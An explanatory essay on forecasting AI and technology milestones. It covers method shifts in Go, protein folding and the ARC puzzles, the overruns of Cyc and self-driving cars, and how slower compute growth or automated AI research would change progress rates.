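Thirty-five groups entered the first CASP protein structure prediction contest, and by 2016 that number had tripled without steady progress on the hardest proteins. A forecaster that year could reasonably have concluded that laboratory accuracy was decades away. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 GDT across all categories.

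The 2018 result gave a useful warning. A line from 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018 reaches 90 in early 2022, only about a year late. The scores of other groups were a warning too. The next two had medians of 52.5 and 52.4, also using deep neural networks, so most of the gain over 2016 was not specific to DeepMind. A line from 40 to 52.5 reaches 90 in 2024, about four years late but much sooner than the record up to 2016 suggested. (Each contest uses different proteins, so these lines are rough.)

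DeepMind's effort was large for the field. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, including David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo. But in 2021 a university team came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with much less computing, after hearing an outline of how it worked. As with KataGo, the size of the first successful project is a poor guide to how much effort the method needs.

### The ARC puzzles

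In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable, but language models could at first solve almost none.

A contest in 2020 attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the tasks. By June 2024, when a new contest opened with a top prize for reaching 85 per cent, the best score was 33 per cent. Extending that trend in log-odds puts the best score at 85 per cent about 14 years after June 2024, and extending it in a straight line puts it there after 16. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a *reasoning model*, had scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering.

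This jump is also smaller when compared at equal computing. Contest entries had to run on a small, fixed amount of hardware with no internet access, while o3 had neither limit and had also trained on most of the public practice puzzles. But the best score under the contest's rules rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the same months, as some of the 1,430 teams found ways to keep training a language model on each new puzzle. About two fifths of the rise from 33 to 87.5 per cent therefore took place within the contest's limits, and the old trend had broken under those limits before o3 appeared.

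The organisers, now the ARC Prize Foundation, have since published two harder versions. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games whose rules players must discover. With the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in early September. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that included features designed by its developer, OpenAI. Comparing that score with the 0.5 per cent from March would count the change of harness as progress.

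These rises could have happened without another change of method. The designers chose puzzles that models at the time couldn't do, so scores started at the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, and steady progress can look like a leap once models reach the steep part. The best ARC-AGI-3 score was about 30 per cent in late July. In log-odds, it had been rising by roughly one unit a month since the launch. At that rate, it would have been in the sixties in early September, and it was. Someone who suspects a change of method should check whether scores on other tests jumped at the same time.

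### Effort that the field didn't count

Counting the people who worked on Go, protein prediction or ARC would have missed much of the work that mattered. Grace lists nine Go programs by individuals or pairs and five by university groups. If each university group had about four people, around 35 people were working on Go, many of them part-time. AlphaGo's team would have increased that number by half. Meanwhile, thousands of researchers were improving neural networks for recognising images and speech, and chip companies were making GPUs faster for video games.

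Suppose that 10,000 people were working on neural networks and 1 per cent of their work turned out to be useful for Go. That would add the equivalent of 100 people, about three times the number of Go programmers. If the number of neural network researchers was doubling every two years while the number of Go programmers stayed the same, the effort relevant to Go was growing quickly, but a count of Go programmers would not show it.

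Protein prediction relied even more on work from other fields. Biologists had spent decades determining the roughly 170,000 structures that DeepMind used for training, and others had sequenced the related proteins that show which parts of a chain evolve together. Physicists helped work out how to extract that signal. Several groups used networks from image recognition in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 used ideas from language processing. For ARC, the outside effort came from nearly the whole language-model industry, whose work was not aimed at ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

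Grace admits that outside work is hard to measure but suggests assuming that it stays roughly stable over a few years. This assumption is sensible for a self-contained field, but it fails when a neighbouring field is growing quickly, which is also when an imported method is most likely.

### When failure has two explanations

A long run of failures may mean that a problem is hard or that people have been using the wrong approach. Nicholas Wu (2026) builds an economic model of this ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. A solver can develop new approaches at a cost, and divides a fixed amount of effort among the existing ones. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and a flawed one never works. The problem is either easy or hard, and a sound approach takes longer on average to solve a hard problem. The solver sees only whether the problem has been solved.

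If the difficulty is known, the chance that an approach is sound after effort K without success is

ν e<sup>−λK</sup> ÷ (ν e<sup>−λK</sup> + 1 − ν)

where ν is the chance at the start and λ is the rate at which a sound approach succeeds. This only ever falls. The best plan is to work on each approach up to a fixed limit, drop it, and never return.

When the difficulty is unknown, failure on one approach changes the outlook for the others. In a simplified example, each approach has an even chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds with probability 90 per cent if the problem is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard. The solver tries one approach for a year, then another, then a third:

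| | Chance the first approach is sound | Chance the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After the first fails | 33% | 63% |
| After the second fails | 38% | 75% |
| After the third fails | 41% | 84% |

When the second approach fails, the problem seems harder, so a year was a less thorough test of the first approach. The first approach therefore looks better, and a fresh one looks less attractive. Wu proves that the best plan in his model alternates between trying a new approach and returning to share effort among all the approaches so far, with a higher limit each time.

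Go programmers returned to an old idea, neural networks. NeuroGo, from 1996, combined several networks that each judged the board in a different way, and it never came close to professional strength. Its failure could have meant that neural networks were wrong for Go, or that Go needed far more computing and data than anyone had in 1996. Wu's model captures this ambiguity but leaves out part of the reason programmers returned, because approaches in the model don't improve while nobody is using them. Between 1996 and 2014, computing became much cheaper and researchers in other fields learned how to train larger networks.

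The model also changes how to interpret a record of failed effort, such as the researcher-years that Cotton-Barratt's method uses. In the example above, ten years of failure with one approach leave a 57 per cent chance that the problem is hard, not much more than at the start, because by then the approach itself is probably flawed and more work on it gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty. If ten different approaches each fail for a year, the chance rises to 99.6 per cent. A forecaster should therefore find out how many different approaches people have tried as well as how long they worked. Before 2006, people had tried few different approaches to Go.

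Fields may stay with one approach for too long. In a second version of Wu's model, an entrepreneur using an investor's money tries fewer new approaches than would be best for the two of them together. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* suggests a more ordinary reason why work on hand-written Go rules went on for years, which is that people build careers and organisations around a method over a decade or so. If this is common, a stalled field with a single dominant approach has more room for a change of method than its record suggests.

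### Adding a chance of a shift

A forecaster can turn all this into a procedure:

1. Compare the newest result with older ones at equal computing and with teams of similar size. If the jump disappears, it came from greater effort, and the old trend may still hold for projects of the old size.
2. Look for methods arriving from other fields. Unusual gains by several small teams using the same borrowed technique are a strong sign. Neural networks in Go in 2015, in protein prediction by 2018 and language models in the 2024 ARC contest all fit this description.
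3. If a shift has happened, start a new trend from that point and give the older data little weight.
4. If it hasn't, forecast from the current method and add a yearly chance that a new one will replace it.

For the last step, suppose that the current method will reach a milestone in 20 years. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a shift, after which two years of work remain. For the milestone to arrive within ten years, the shift has to come in the first eight:

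1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 34%

Without the allowance, the forecast would have given no chance at all of success within ten years. The median date moves much less, from 20 years to about 15 and a half. The result depends on both guesses:

| Yearly chance of a shift | Within 10 years, if 2 years of work remain | Within 10 years, if 5 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 10% |
| 5% | 34% | 23% |
| 10% | 57% | 41% |

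Many changes of method leave more work than this. After Monte Carlo tree search arrived, Go programs still needed about ten years to beat the best players. If half of all changes leave two years of work and the other half leave more than ten, the 34 per cent falls to 18 per cent.

The trend in this calculation should come from a period with a single method. The rate of one stone a year for Go programs already includes the gain from Monte Carlo tree search, so adding a separate chance of a change of method would count some of that progress twice.

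### Where the yearly chance could come from

The simplest way to estimate how often methods shift is to count past shifts. Go had two between 1968 and 2017, Monte Carlo tree search and deep neural networks, a rate of about 4 per cent a year. Because this estimate rests on only two events, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 14 per cent a year. In the example above, that range puts the chance of success within ten years between 4 and 70 per cent.

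Using more fields would narrow the interval, but only if the forecaster chooses them before looking at how they progressed. People write about Go, AlphaFold and ARC because the results were sudden. In the six areas of algorithms that Grace studied, improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Stockfish's jump in 2020 came long after computers had overtaken people. Adding five fields with 30 years of history each and no shifts would reduce the estimate from 4 per cent a year to 1 per cent, and the chance of success within ten years from 28 per cent to 8 per cent.

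The forecaster can start from the count and adjust it for the field. It can be raised if a neighbouring field is booming, or if a method failed years ago for lack of computing that is now cheap. If many different approaches have all failed, that is a reason to lower it. General excitement is a poor guide. When Brundage reviewed his own forecasts about AI, he found them most accurate where he could extrapolate from numbers, and less accurate where he had relied on a few bullish experts or a vague sense that a subject was hot.

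One objection is that an allowance for unknown methods can excuse any forecast. The forecaster can say there was a shift if the milestone arrives early, and that there was none if it arrives on the trend's date. Someone who wants an early date can also raise the yearly chance of a shift, and nobody can show that 10 per cent is wrong for a single field.

This complaint is fair when a forecaster brings up a method shift only after a forecast has missed. It is weaker if, before the result is known, the forecaster writes down the yearly chance of a shift, the work that would remain after one, and what would count as one. For Go in 2014, a shift might have been defined as a program gaining three stones in a year on the same hardware. Forecasts for many fields can then be checked together. At 5 per cent a year, about 8 of 20 fields should have at least one shift within ten years. If only one does,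 the 5 per cent estimate was much too high.

In this form, the allowance for a shift in method can only bring a forecast date forward. But the 20-year trend may itself be too optimistic, and some projects have run decades late waiting for a method that never came. A forecaster who allows for lucky breaks but not for delays will be too early on average, even if their yearly chance of a shift is exactly right.

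## Testing the forecast against projects that took longer than planned

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people type it in. Unusually, he forecast the effort it would need as well as the date. The companies building self-driving cars mostly forecast only dates. Cyc and self-driving cars both took longer than planned, and there are enough records of each to work out what a forecaster could have known at the time.

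### Lenat's estimate for Cyc

AI programs of the early 1980s that imitated human experts tended to fail as soon as a question went outside their specialty. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed this on missing everyday knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. They planned to enter a one-volume desk encyclopedia into a database, along with everything its writers assumed their readers already knew. It had about 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long, and they expected each person to enter a paragraph a day. With 200 working days a year, that gives

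30,000 ÷ 200 = 150 person-years

They allowed about a decade, which implies an average of 15 people.

The forecast was weakest in its estimate of unwritten, common-sense knowledge. In autumn 1985 each new article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. The last 27,000 articles would need 2,700 such entries at that rate, but about 650,000 at two dozen per article. No one had observed the lower rate, so a careful forecaster in 1985 would have given a very wide range for the total.

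To their credit, Lenat and colleagues wrote down what would count as failure. The encyclopedia had about 400 kinds of article, and they would rethink the whole project if representing one of each was not within reach after a few years. They were less strict about whether Cyc made other AI programs work better. If it didn't, they wrote, Cyc might not be big enough yet, an explanation they could give however large it grew.

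Lenat's estimates grew over the years, and what they covered changed too:

| Year | Estimate | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Tens of millions of dollars and 20 years | The whole project |
| 1985 | 150 person-years and about 10 years | Entering a desk encyclopedia |
| 1986 | 250,000 rules, and either 350 or at least 1,000 person-years | Completing Cyc |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts, by 1994 or 1995 | Cyc learning more easily by reading than by hand entry |
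| 2001 | 100 million assertions, by 2007 | Cyc knowing as much as a typical person |

The 1986 row has two labour figures because later accounts differ. The IT History Society gives 350 person-years, and another account gives at least 1,000 and probably twice that.

### What Cyc took and what it achieved

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, reports that it took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years to produce 30 million rules. The labour is about six times the lower 1986 estimate but matches the top of the higher one. The number of rules is 120 times the number estimated.

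Cyc would have finished early if the milestone had been a number of rules. Another article by Lenat called *CYC*, published in 1995, reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. That is four times the 1986 target for less than a third of the lower labour estimate, though an axiom may be easier to write than what Lenat called a rule in 1986. One axiom is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Lenat meant hand entry only to "prime the pump", after which Cyc would learn for itself, but a million axioms had not been enough for that.

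Counting rules therefore measured how much work people had done, but showed little of what Cyc could do. The project was 400 per cent complete in 1995 by its 1986 target, but only 1.5 per cent complete in 2001 by that year's target, even though it had more assertions.

People who knew Cyc disagree about its value. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reports that it was ready for commercial use after 31 years. It had detected possible insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other because they had once sat side by side. Lenat considered its general knowledge essentially done, with mainly specialist subjects left to add. In Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the AI researcher Ken Forbus credits the project with first showing that written logic can capture a significant part of common sense. His group used its representations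 for decades. Wolfram calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but he never managed to use it himself. Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence and thinks the company's secrecy made matters worse.

A large database that some researchers and customers found useful is an achievement, but the forecast was for a system that would keep learning by itself, and nobody outside the company has seen one.

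### Where the Cyc forecast went wrong

Cyc had used about 100 person-years of labour by 1995, instead of the planned 150. At ten person-years a year, the missing 50 would explain a five-year delay, but the project was still unfinished 30 years later.

The larger errors concerned difficulty and method. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes Cyc's central assumption, that content was "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI". This was partly right, since today's language models also depend on an enormous amount of content, but they learn it from text rather than from hand-written rules. Marcus argued in 2023 that correcting a language model's individual mistakes leaves others like them, and that Cyc was an attempt at something more robust. This defence of Cyc's method is weaker now because language models have improved a great deal since then.

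In 1995 a forecaster could have ignored the rule count and treated Cyc as a project with 100 person-years behind it and no visible progress towards learning by itself. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform rule, spread over the next three factors of ten, would have given it a 43 per cent chance of success by 2,000 person-years. Laplace's rule would have given 95 per cent. The log-uniform forecast holds up much better here, because it rated failure slightly more likely than success.

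### Counting the money spent on self-driving cars

Around 2017, according to The Detroit Bureau, several carmakers told journalists they would offer self-driving vehicles by the 2021 or 2022 model years. Plenty of money went into the effort, but it is hard to tell how much of it paid for research.

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* describes such investment as a measure of what it takes to reach a tipping point in AI. It counted about $80 billion in more than 160 deals, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will $80 Billion Investment in Self-Driving Cars Be a Waste?* (2018). The deals covered makers of chips, sensors, maps and ride-hailing apps, and they included acquisitions, which don't necessarily pay for new research.

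The news site The Information made a narrower count, covering development costs at 30 companies. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* reports a total of at least $16 billion, about half of it spent by Alphabet's Waymo, General Motors' Cruise, and Uber.

The most quoted figure for investment in self-driving cars is $100 billion, which Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* attributes to the consultancy McKinsey. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* describes it as what car and technology companies spent from 2010 to 2021, but The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now* describes it as venture capital.

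Mixing these counts produces false growth rates, and any growth-rate ratio based on them would be unusable. The Detroit Bureau describes the $16 billion reported in 2020 as having "risen to $100 billion", which would mean that spending grew sixfold in a couple of years. Comparing the $100 billion with Brookings' figure would suggest that investment almost stopped after 2017.

Even with a perfect count of spending, a forecaster could not have predicted a date, because nobody knew how much a billion dollars would improve reliability. Estimating that required a measure of progress.

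### Miles between interventions

The best-known measure was the average distance a test car drove before its human safety driver took over. California required companies testing there to report these interventions.

Suppose a company's average was 1,000 miles in one year, 4,000 the next and 5,000 the year after, and that the average must reach 500,000 miles before the company can do without a driver. It would have to grow by another factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. That would take 5.7 years at the average pace of the two yearly increases, but almost 21 years at the pace of the second increase alone.

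The average also depends on where the cars drive. A car that goes 10,000 miles between interventions in the suburbs and 1,000 in a city centre averages about 5,300 if it does 90 per cent of its miles in the suburbs. If the company moves to an even split to practise on harder streets, the average falls to about 1,800, although the car is as good as before. A company could also raise its average by staying on quiet roads.

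Companies also had some discretion over which interventions to report, and many interventions were precautions that would not have prevented a crash. Once a company removes the safety driver, the measure no longer applies.

Crash rates are closer to what passengers care about, but they are hard to compare. Companies have to report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. A fair comparison also needs human drivers on the same streets at the same times of day. The worst crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a huge amount of driving. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate were the same, the chance of driving N million miles without one would be e<sup>−N ÷ 100</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent at 300 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles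 without a fatal crash, which would take a test fleet 300 years at a million miles a year.

### Why the last part took longest

By 2022 self-driving cars still had trouble with construction sites, animals, traffic cones, crossing guards and left turns across oncoming traffic. Hot Air's *Even after 100 billion self driving cars are a bust* (2022) quotes a report that Cruise had recalled all its cars after a failed left turn contributed to a crash that injured two people. Donnelly guessed in the blog post *Derek Zoolander* that the industry had got "maybe 90% of the way there".

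Whether a project that is 90 per cent of the way there is close to finished depends on the scale used to measure progress. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles drives 99.9 per cent of miles safely. If a driverless taxi can make only one such mistake in a million miles, it has to reach 99.9999 per cent. The first car is less than 0.1 percentage points short of that target, but it is only halfway there if progress is measured in factors of ten, starting from one mistake per mile.

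The second half is slower because the remaining mistakes happen in rare situations. If a situation comes up once in a million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a year has a 37 per cent chance of not meeting it in a given year, and needs about ten years to collect ten examples. A fleet 20 times as large needs six months. Simulation helps, but mostly with situations that engineers have already thought of. Each tenfold improvement in reliability can therefore take about ten times as much driving, so progress is steady only while mileage grows exponentially.

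Some of the remaining work falls outside research. A company needs permission to operate, and in each city it has to find depots and chargers and hire people to clean the cars and help when they get stuck. It also has to make the rides profitable. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger. If running a car costs $1 a mile, each mile with a passenger costs nearly $2. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles, and better driving software doesn't remove those miles.

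### How late were they?

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. On 2 September 2026 Waymo opened its cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, the most in any month so far. If a ride averages five miles and half of all miles are driven without passengers, the California fleet alone covers about 15 million miles a month and would cover 300 million in 20 months.

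Whether the forecast of 2021 was wrong depends on the milestone. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so 2021 was slightly late for a driverless taxi service somewhere, but about five years early for a service in a dozen cities. The Conversation counts only one level of the industry's standard scale of automation as truly driverless. If that means a car that can drive anywhere a person can, the milestone has not been reached, because Waymo's cars operate only in chosen areas. The carmakers had promised vehicles for sale and missed their dates.

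The main errors were in the progress scale and the assumed difficulty. People thought a car that could handle most roads was nearly finished, and underestimated how reliable it would need to be without a driver. The effort counts were poor, but better ones would not have corrected that mistake. The method is less likely to explain the delay than it was for Cyc, because Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has continued to use several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, though its software now relies much more on neural networks.

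The pessimists also made a forecast, which Jalopnik reported in October 2022 as an "emerging consensus" that robotaxis might be decades away or might never come. Four years later, Waymo was giving about 51,000 rides a day in California. The consensus was hard to justify even at the time, since Waymo had been running driverless taxis in Arizona for two years. The pessimists seem to have given more weight to their disappointment with the carmakers' dates than to a service people could already use.

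### What a late project can't show

Missed deadlines don't show that the money made no difference, because nobody can observe the same project with a smaller budget. Suppose a milestone needs $100 billion of research, and an industry that spends $10 billion a year promises it in five years. It arrives in ten, five years late. With half the annual budget it would have taken 20 years, so the extra spending saved ten.

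Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. Cruise and Uber were among the biggest spenders, and both gave up on building their own robotaxis, while Waymo succeeded. Perhaps Waymo used its money better, or perhaps early success helped it keep its funding while the others lost theirs.

Choosing cases because they were late also biases the conclusions. Suppose forecasters are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of two in either direction. Half of all projects will finish late, and the median late project will take 1.6 times as long as forecast. Someone who studied only the late projects might multiply every forecast by 1.6, and three quarters of all projects would then finish before their corrected dates. Studying only cases like Go, where programs won earlier than many experts expected, would lead to the opposite mistake. The log-uniform rule's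 success on Cyc should be treated with the same caution, because a case chosen for its failure will always favour the more pessimistic rule.

Leaving out unfinished projects is just as misleading. Suppose ten projects were all due in ten years. Five finish on time and the other five are still going after 40. A list of only the completed projects would show every project finishing on time. The list should include the unfinished ones, with a duration of "more than 40 years".

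A fair sample starts from forecasts instead of outcomes. For example, someone could take every dated prediction in one magazine from 1985, or every milestone in an old survey, and find out what happened to each.

### Scoring an old forecast

The scorer should begin with the original document, especially for Cyc's 1986 estimate, because later accounts of it differ by a factor of three to six on labour. The original may also show that a well-known estimate covered less work than people remember. The 1985 estimate of 150 person-years was for entering an encyclopedia, so comparing it with the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc as a whole would exaggerate the error.

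Next, the scorer should use only what people could have known at the time. Someone testing a method on self-driving cars as of March 2018 could use Brookings' $80 billion and the carmakers' promised dates. The $16 billion and $100 billion counts came later, as did General Motors' 2024 announcement that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. A scorer can easily break this rule by accident, for instance by counting only Waymo's spending because Waymo turned out to be the company that mattered. Choosing the milestone, the measures and the formula before looking at the result makes this mistake less likely.

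Errors in forecasts of dates and amounts of effort are best expressed as factors and averaged in logarithms. If one project takes half as long as forecast and another takes twice as long, the logarithms cancel, as they should. The plain average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would suggest that projects take 25 per cent longer than forecast. Lenat's 1983 forecast of 20 years for Cyc was too short by a factor of at least two, but the exact factor is unknown because Cyc was never finished.

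If the forecaster also predicted the effort, the scorer can rerun the formula with the actual effort. Any error that disappears came from the effort prediction, as did a small part of Cyc's delay. The remaining error came from the assumed difficulty or the method.

Probabilities need a different measure. A common one is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to a profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat put his odds of success at 10 to 20 per cent before he began. If the project is counted as a failure, a forecast of 15 per cent scores 0.02. A backer who was 80 per cent sure of success would score 0.64.

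Lenat's first forecast was therefore a good one, even though the project failed. He became more confident later. Halfway through the planned decade, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in their report *CYC* that the project might conclude within five years. Counting only the 1983 odds or only the later promises would misrepresent how well he forecast, so a fair record includes every forecast he made, each scored against what he knew at the time.

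## Forecasting when the amount of effort is about to change

A forecast that extrapolates a trend over calendar time assumes that research effort will keep growing as it has. For AI, effort may soon start growing more slowly or more quickly than that. Companies may not find the money, power and chips to keep expanding their computing at the old rate. Or AI systems may take over much of the research, which would add labour far faster than any company can hire people.

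### If computing grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency follows the Jones equation, with experimental compute as the only research input, so in the long run it grows at *r* times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

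growth of horizon = elasticity of horizon to training compute × (1 + *r*) × growth of computing

The 1 stands for larger training runs, and *r* stands for the better methods that come from more experiments. If *r* and the elasticity stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

They put the elasticity at 0.454, so doubling the training compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37 if the methods stay the same. For OpenAI they use an *r* of 0.95, taken from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, which implies that the horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute. This is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's record for 2018–2025, when the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

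For the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In these projections, computing grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They extended the final rate beyond 2030 and assumed that chips keep improving as before. Under these assumptions, a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success arrives two years later than on the simple trend. A one-month horizon arrives four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029, and seven years later at 80 per cent success.

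A slowdown delays long horizons more because more of their doublings come after it. Suppose the growth of computing falls to a third of its old rate, so that the doubling time rises from 7 months to 21. Each later doubling then takes 14 months longer, and a milestone three doublings past the slowdown arrives three and a half years late. Reaching the same milestone at 80 per cent success takes another 2.3 doublings, because the 80 per cent horizon is about five times shorter, so it arrives more than six years late.

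### Adding the researchers back

Leaving out researchers makes the model simple, but most people would expect staff to count for something. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a share of the research input:

growth of horizon = elasticity × [(1 + *r* × computing's weight) × growth of computing + *r* × labour's weight × growth of staff]

They assume a labour weight of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, and conclude that halving the growth of computing would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the simpler model. A four-month doubling time would then become 7.3 months (4 ÷ 0.55) instead of 8.

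The 0.67 looks like a slip, since Ho and Whitfill's two thirds was computing's share of research spending. The staff figure is also lower than the two- to threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Neither matters much. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year before the slowdown, the formula gives these reductions, with the new doubling time in brackets:

| | Staff grow 1.6-fold a year | Staff grow 2.5-fold a year |
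|---|---|---|
| Labour's weight 0.67 | 42% (6.9 months) | 36% (6.3 months) |
| Labour's weight 0.33 | 46% (7.5 months) | 44% (7.1 months) |

All of these assume that companies keep hiring at the old rate while their computing slows. Whitfill and colleagues think hiring and computing would probably slow together, because the same investors pay for both, and in that case the full halving would apply again.

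### Does the horizon really follow computing?

The historical record can't confirm the model, because the horizon and computing both grew steadily. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and separately tested one of the model's assumptions, that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute if methods stay fixed. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way.

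A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, or 95 per cent after an adjustment for how well each developer had balanced model size and training text. That is a good fit over a roughly 10,000-fold range. But most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and METR measured the Llama ones less carefully than usual. The line also flattens slightly at the top. When the researchers allowed for that curve, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Such a small bend in so little data should not move a forecast by five years, so the change mainly shows that the longer delay estimates are fragile.

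METR's newer data are a harder test for the model, because the doubling time since 2024 is less than half of the one for the full series. To explain this through computing alone, computing would have had to double 2.2 times as fast, growing about 14-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The figures for chips and spending show no increase close to that size. Training reasoning models may have made each unit of computing more useful, or AI systems may have begun to help with the research. Either would change the constants that the model holds fixed.

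The faster trend also shortens the delays. If the doubling time rises from 3 months to 9 instead of from 7 to 21, each doubling after the slowdown adds 6 months of delay instead of 14. On the trend since 2024, a model reaches a horizon of one work month in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. The forecast of 2033 was reasonable given the data in 2025, but its starting pace now looks too slow. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates, but it is useful only while AI systems do little of the research.

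### Solomonoff's artificial researchers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already tried to forecast what happens when they do a lot of it. Ray Solomonoff, an American AI researcher, laid out a series of milestones:

| Milestone | His estimate in 1985 |
|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 |
| Machines that can usefully improve themselves, and machines that learn from almost any English text | 5 to 10 years after the theory |
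| A machine near human level in chosen fields, such as science | A few years later |
| Machines equal to the whole computer science community | About 10 years later |
| Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years later |

He judged the first gap by feel, but he calculated the last one. Let the size of the research community, people and machines together, start at 1. Then

yearly increase in the community = spending × computing per dollar

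growth rate of computing per dollar = 0.173 × size of the community

The 0.173 is ln 2 ÷ 4, so the computing that a dollar buys doubles every four years with a community of the original size, as in Solomonoff's day, and every two years with a community twice as large. Spending is 1 if a year's budget would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price.

Each purchase of machines makes the next purchase cheaper, and the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. This takes 4.62 years with spending of 1, 11.11 years with 0.1, and 21.51 years with 0.01. Solving the equations again gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Spending a hundred times less delays the result by only 17 years because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

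To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper in 40 years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's leading computer scientists, would then cost $100 million. A budget of $10 million a year corresponds to spending of 0.1, which gives his figure of 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought the community would probably have grown a hundredfold by then. If the machines did not affect prices, the same budget would need about 30 years to produce that growth.

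In terms of the Jones equation, he assumed a λ of 1 and a β of 0, meaning researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. The history of computer chips contradicts the second assumption, since sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers. If β is above zero, the machines have to multiply faster than the problems get harder, and whether they would is an empirical question.

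### Can software progress sustain itself?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up that question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stops growing, so progress can come only from better software, in which they include training methods and data. They ask whether progress would speed up or fade.

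In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

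The dividing line is a doubling of the papers required, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. The Jones equation gives the same answer. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β, so it rises when λ is larger than β. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1 ÷ r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, then:

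| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 10 months |
| 1 | The same time | 5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.4 months |

Progress can therefore be fast for a while even if it eventually slows. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. They reason that a company able to train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and before long perhaps millions.

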